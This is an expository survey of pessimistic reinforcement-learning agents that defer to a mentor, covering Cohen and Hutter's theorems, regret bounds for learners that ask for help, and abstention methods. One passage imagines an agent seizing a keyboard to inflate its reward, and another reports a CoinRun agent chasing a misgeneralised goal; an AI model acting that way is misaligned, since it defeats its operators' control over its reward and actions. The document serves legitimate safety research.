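In each round, the agent adds models to a set in order of their current probability, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of pessimism. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its worst-case value is the lowest value it has under any model in the set. The agent's own policy is the one with the highest worst-case value. Raising β adds less probable models to the set, which can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it.

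If the set contains the true environment, no policy's worst-case value is above its true value, just as no lower confidence bound exceeds the true average on the clean event. The loss from following the agent's policy instead of the best policy π⋆ is then at most

true value of π⋆ − worst-case value of π⋆

As with the LCB rule, this depends only on how much the agent underrates the best policy.

The agent leaves models out of its set because they are improbable, however extreme their predictions are, so β is not the confidence level of an interval around each policy's value. With β = 0.95, a model with a probability of 4 percent can fall outside the set even if it predicts disaster. No number of pulls guarantees a narrow margin, either. Even if an action has worked a thousand times, its worst-case value will be low if one model in the set predicts that it will fail tomorrow.

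### An untried treatment

The agent also keeps a list of possible mentor policies and updates their probabilities whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one mentor policy according to their current probabilities and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were right. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, for example drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

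Suppose an old treatment always gives a reward of 0.6. A new one gives 1 for a good recovery and 0.2 for a poor one. In model G, seven patients in eight recover well on the new treatment, for an average of 0.9. In model B, only one in eight does, for an average of 0.3. The agent initially assigns G a probability of 70 percent, and β is 0.95, so both models are in the set. The agent assigns equal probability to the mentor always using the new treatment and to the mentor always using the old one.

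The mentor in fact uses the new treatment, and the first two patients recover well.

| Good recoveries seen | Probability of G | Worst-case value of new | Agent's own choice | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | Old | 5% |
| 1 | 94% | 0.3 | Old | 14% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.9 | New | 0 |

The chance of deferring rises after the first demonstration because it shows which treatment the mentor uses. The chance falls to zero once the agent's choice is as good as the mentor's in the only model left in the set. An agent that averaged over both models would have used the new treatment from the start, since that treatment's average value was 0.72.

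If the mentor always uses the old treatment, the agent learns this from the first deferral, never defers again, and gives everyone the old treatment. If G is right, the agent loses 0.3 per patient compared with the best policy, although it performs exactly as well as its mentor.

### Reaching the mentor's level

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's probability of deferring and any shortfall of its own policy relative to the mentor's both shrink to zero over time. They assume that the true environment is among the world models and the mentor's policy is among the mentor models. They also assume that the agent's actual rewards stay above some positive amount. The agent must defer whenever its worst-case value is zero, and the last assumption ensures that this happens only finitely often.

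The proof begins with the fact that every model either loses its probability or comes to predict correctly the results of the agent's actual behaviour. The models in the set therefore end up correct about the actions the agent takes, including those it takes by deferring, but they may still be wrong about actions it never takes.

Suppose that the mentor's policy remained better by a fixed margin in infinitely many rounds. The true world model and the true mentor policy keep some positive probability, so the agent would keep drawing this pair and deferring. It would learn what follows from one step of the mentor's policy, then from two steps in a row, and so on. Any advantage within those steps would show up in the worst-case value, and the agent would take it. The mentor's remaining advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting would eventually shrink it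 below the fixed margin, which is a contradiction. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, everything beyond 500 steps is worth less than 0.007.

Deferrals become rare because eventually no plausible pair of models predicts a value clearly higher than that of the agent's own policy. However, they may never stop completely. For example, if the probability of deferring in round t were 1/t, the agent would defer about 14 times in the first million rounds and would keep deferring occasionally forever.

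### Why this is not a regret bound

Cohen and Hutter give no finite-time rate. They write that regret bounds are impossible in such general environments because of traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, a learner cannot tell in advance which is which, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess incurs nearly the largest possible regret.

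The convergence theorem avoids this problem by comparing the agent and the mentor from the same history onward. If the agent has already fallen into a trap nobody can escape, the mentor would do no better from there, so the agent counts as having reached the mentor's level. Regret, however, would include all the reward lost by entering the trap.

Even without traps, the theorem permits linear regret against the best policy, as in the example of the mentor who uses only the old treatment. The total loss relative to the mentor may also be large, because the theorem does not limit how slowly the shortfall shrinks. For example, a shortfall of 1/log t in round t goes to zero but adds up to about 79,000 over a million rounds.

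### Events that have never happened

The second main result limits what the agent does for the first time. An event E is any set of histories that end in an action, for example all histories in which the last action presses a certain button. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

the agent never causes E unless E has happened before. The mentor may still cause it. Here w(μ_E) is the prior probability of a model μ_E that matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The theorem requires the list of models to contain every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, and the true environment must be one of them. Checking whether E has happened must also be possible within related limits. The designers therefore need to know roughly how hard the event is to recognize, but they do not have to define it.

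Until E happens, μ_E and the true model make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule keeps their probabilities in a fixed ratio. Misleading observations can lower the true model's probability, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Setting c = w(μ_E)/(1 − β) shows that μ_E keeps a probability above 1 − β, except with the failure probability in the theorem. The models outside the set have a total probability below 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set. Any policy that causes E at the current step therefore has a worst-case value of zero. The agent follows another policy if one has a positive worst-case value and otherwise defers to the mentor.

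The required pessimism can be extreme. If μ_E has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires β = 0.99999999. Nobody can calculate this value in advance, because μ_E is built from the unknown true environment. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would raise the true model's probability. But this doesn't change the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so if μ_E is a thousand times less probable than the true model, β must still be at least 0.99999.

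### Safe enough and still useful

The same theorem implies that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a computer can recognize such actions within the limits. This rules out good actions as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will not discover the best treatment if the mentor refuses to use it.

Cohen posted a summary, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, on the AI Alignment Forum under the name michaelcohen (2020). In a comment, Rohin Shah doubts that such a method can be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He suggests that at a safe β the agent might always defer. The convergence theorem rules this out in the long run for any fixed β below 1, but the agent could keep deferring for a very long time. Cohen had already acknowledged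 in the post that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts, and that at a safe level of pessimism it may never become much better than a human.

The paper gives a partial answer. It argues informally that people often miss patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what they have observed, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit them. But that β is far below what the safety theorem required in the examples above. The paper also proves that the agent can outperform a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth ½. Whatever β is, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, though this mentor already demonstrates the better action.

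Cohen expects a much lower β to prevent some dangerous behaviour in practice. He imagines an agent that considers two explanations of its reward, one based on its human operators' satisfaction and the other on the keys pressed on a keyboard. Under the second explanation, seizing the keyboard would earn high reward. But if the agent's set of explanations also includes the first, the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard is low because the operators would be unhappy. According to the paper, this argument is informal and deserves less trust than the worry it answers.

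All the guarantees depend on the true environment being in the model class. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption innocuous by using a class that covers essentially every computable environment, but no real computer can run the resulting agent. Cohen proposes approximating the minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts a poor result for the agent's plan. He acknowledges that nobody may find a practical approximation that preserves the safety results.

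### Regret bounds for learners that ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the Bayesian models with a measure of similarity between situations. Let p(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in situation x. The probability of avoiding it over the whole run is the product of these numbers, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner sees only the mentor's answers. It relies on an assumption called local generalization:

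|p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where m(x) is the mentor's action in x. Advice from a similar situation is therefore nearly as safe as advice for the present one.

This assumption is not enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the learner is almost certain to cause it. In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and L = 1. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after about 450,000 wrong actions, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

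The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. With n numerical features, regret is then at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms. The added risk of catastrophe, summed over all rounds, goes to zero as T grows.

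The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to rewards in MDPs without resets. Its learner works as follows:

1. Predict the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. If the mentor has not recommended that action in any recorded state within distance ε, ask and follow the answer.
3. Otherwise take the predicted action, and still ask with a small probability to improve later predictions.

If the learner asks about k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions at random, it makes at most order T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions, up to logarithmic factors. Each wrong action reduces safety by at most Lε, because the mentor recommended the same action in a nearby state. With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the total damage is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). In an MDP, damage can affect the rewards of up to T rounds, so regret is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions has the same order.

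| Features | Order of regret and questions | At T = 1,000,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 |

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this bound compares separate runs of the learner and the mentor from the same starting state, so a learner that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1. The comparison is still with the mentor, who may be far from optimal.

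A learner can compete with the best policy only if a mentor sometimes shows it the best actions. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy proved in 2019 that this is possible with finite sets of states and hypotheses, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the optimal one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a finite-state learner that copies only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Its regret is finite if the mentor always has a positive probability of picking the best action.

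The similarity measure is a weak point in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training but elsewhere during testing. The agent kept running to the right. Two elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability worked better, but only moderately well. To the objection that there may be too few mentors, Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so.

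### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner without a mentor that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing for a reward of zero. The policy is known to work in familiar situations. Its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and that reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from familiar ones is infinite, a learner that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

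The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, and stops acting in parts of it where the data show that acting is harmful. Its expected regret grows more slowly than T when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features. If every situation lies at distance T from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because a single trial could lose about as much as abstaining for the entire run.
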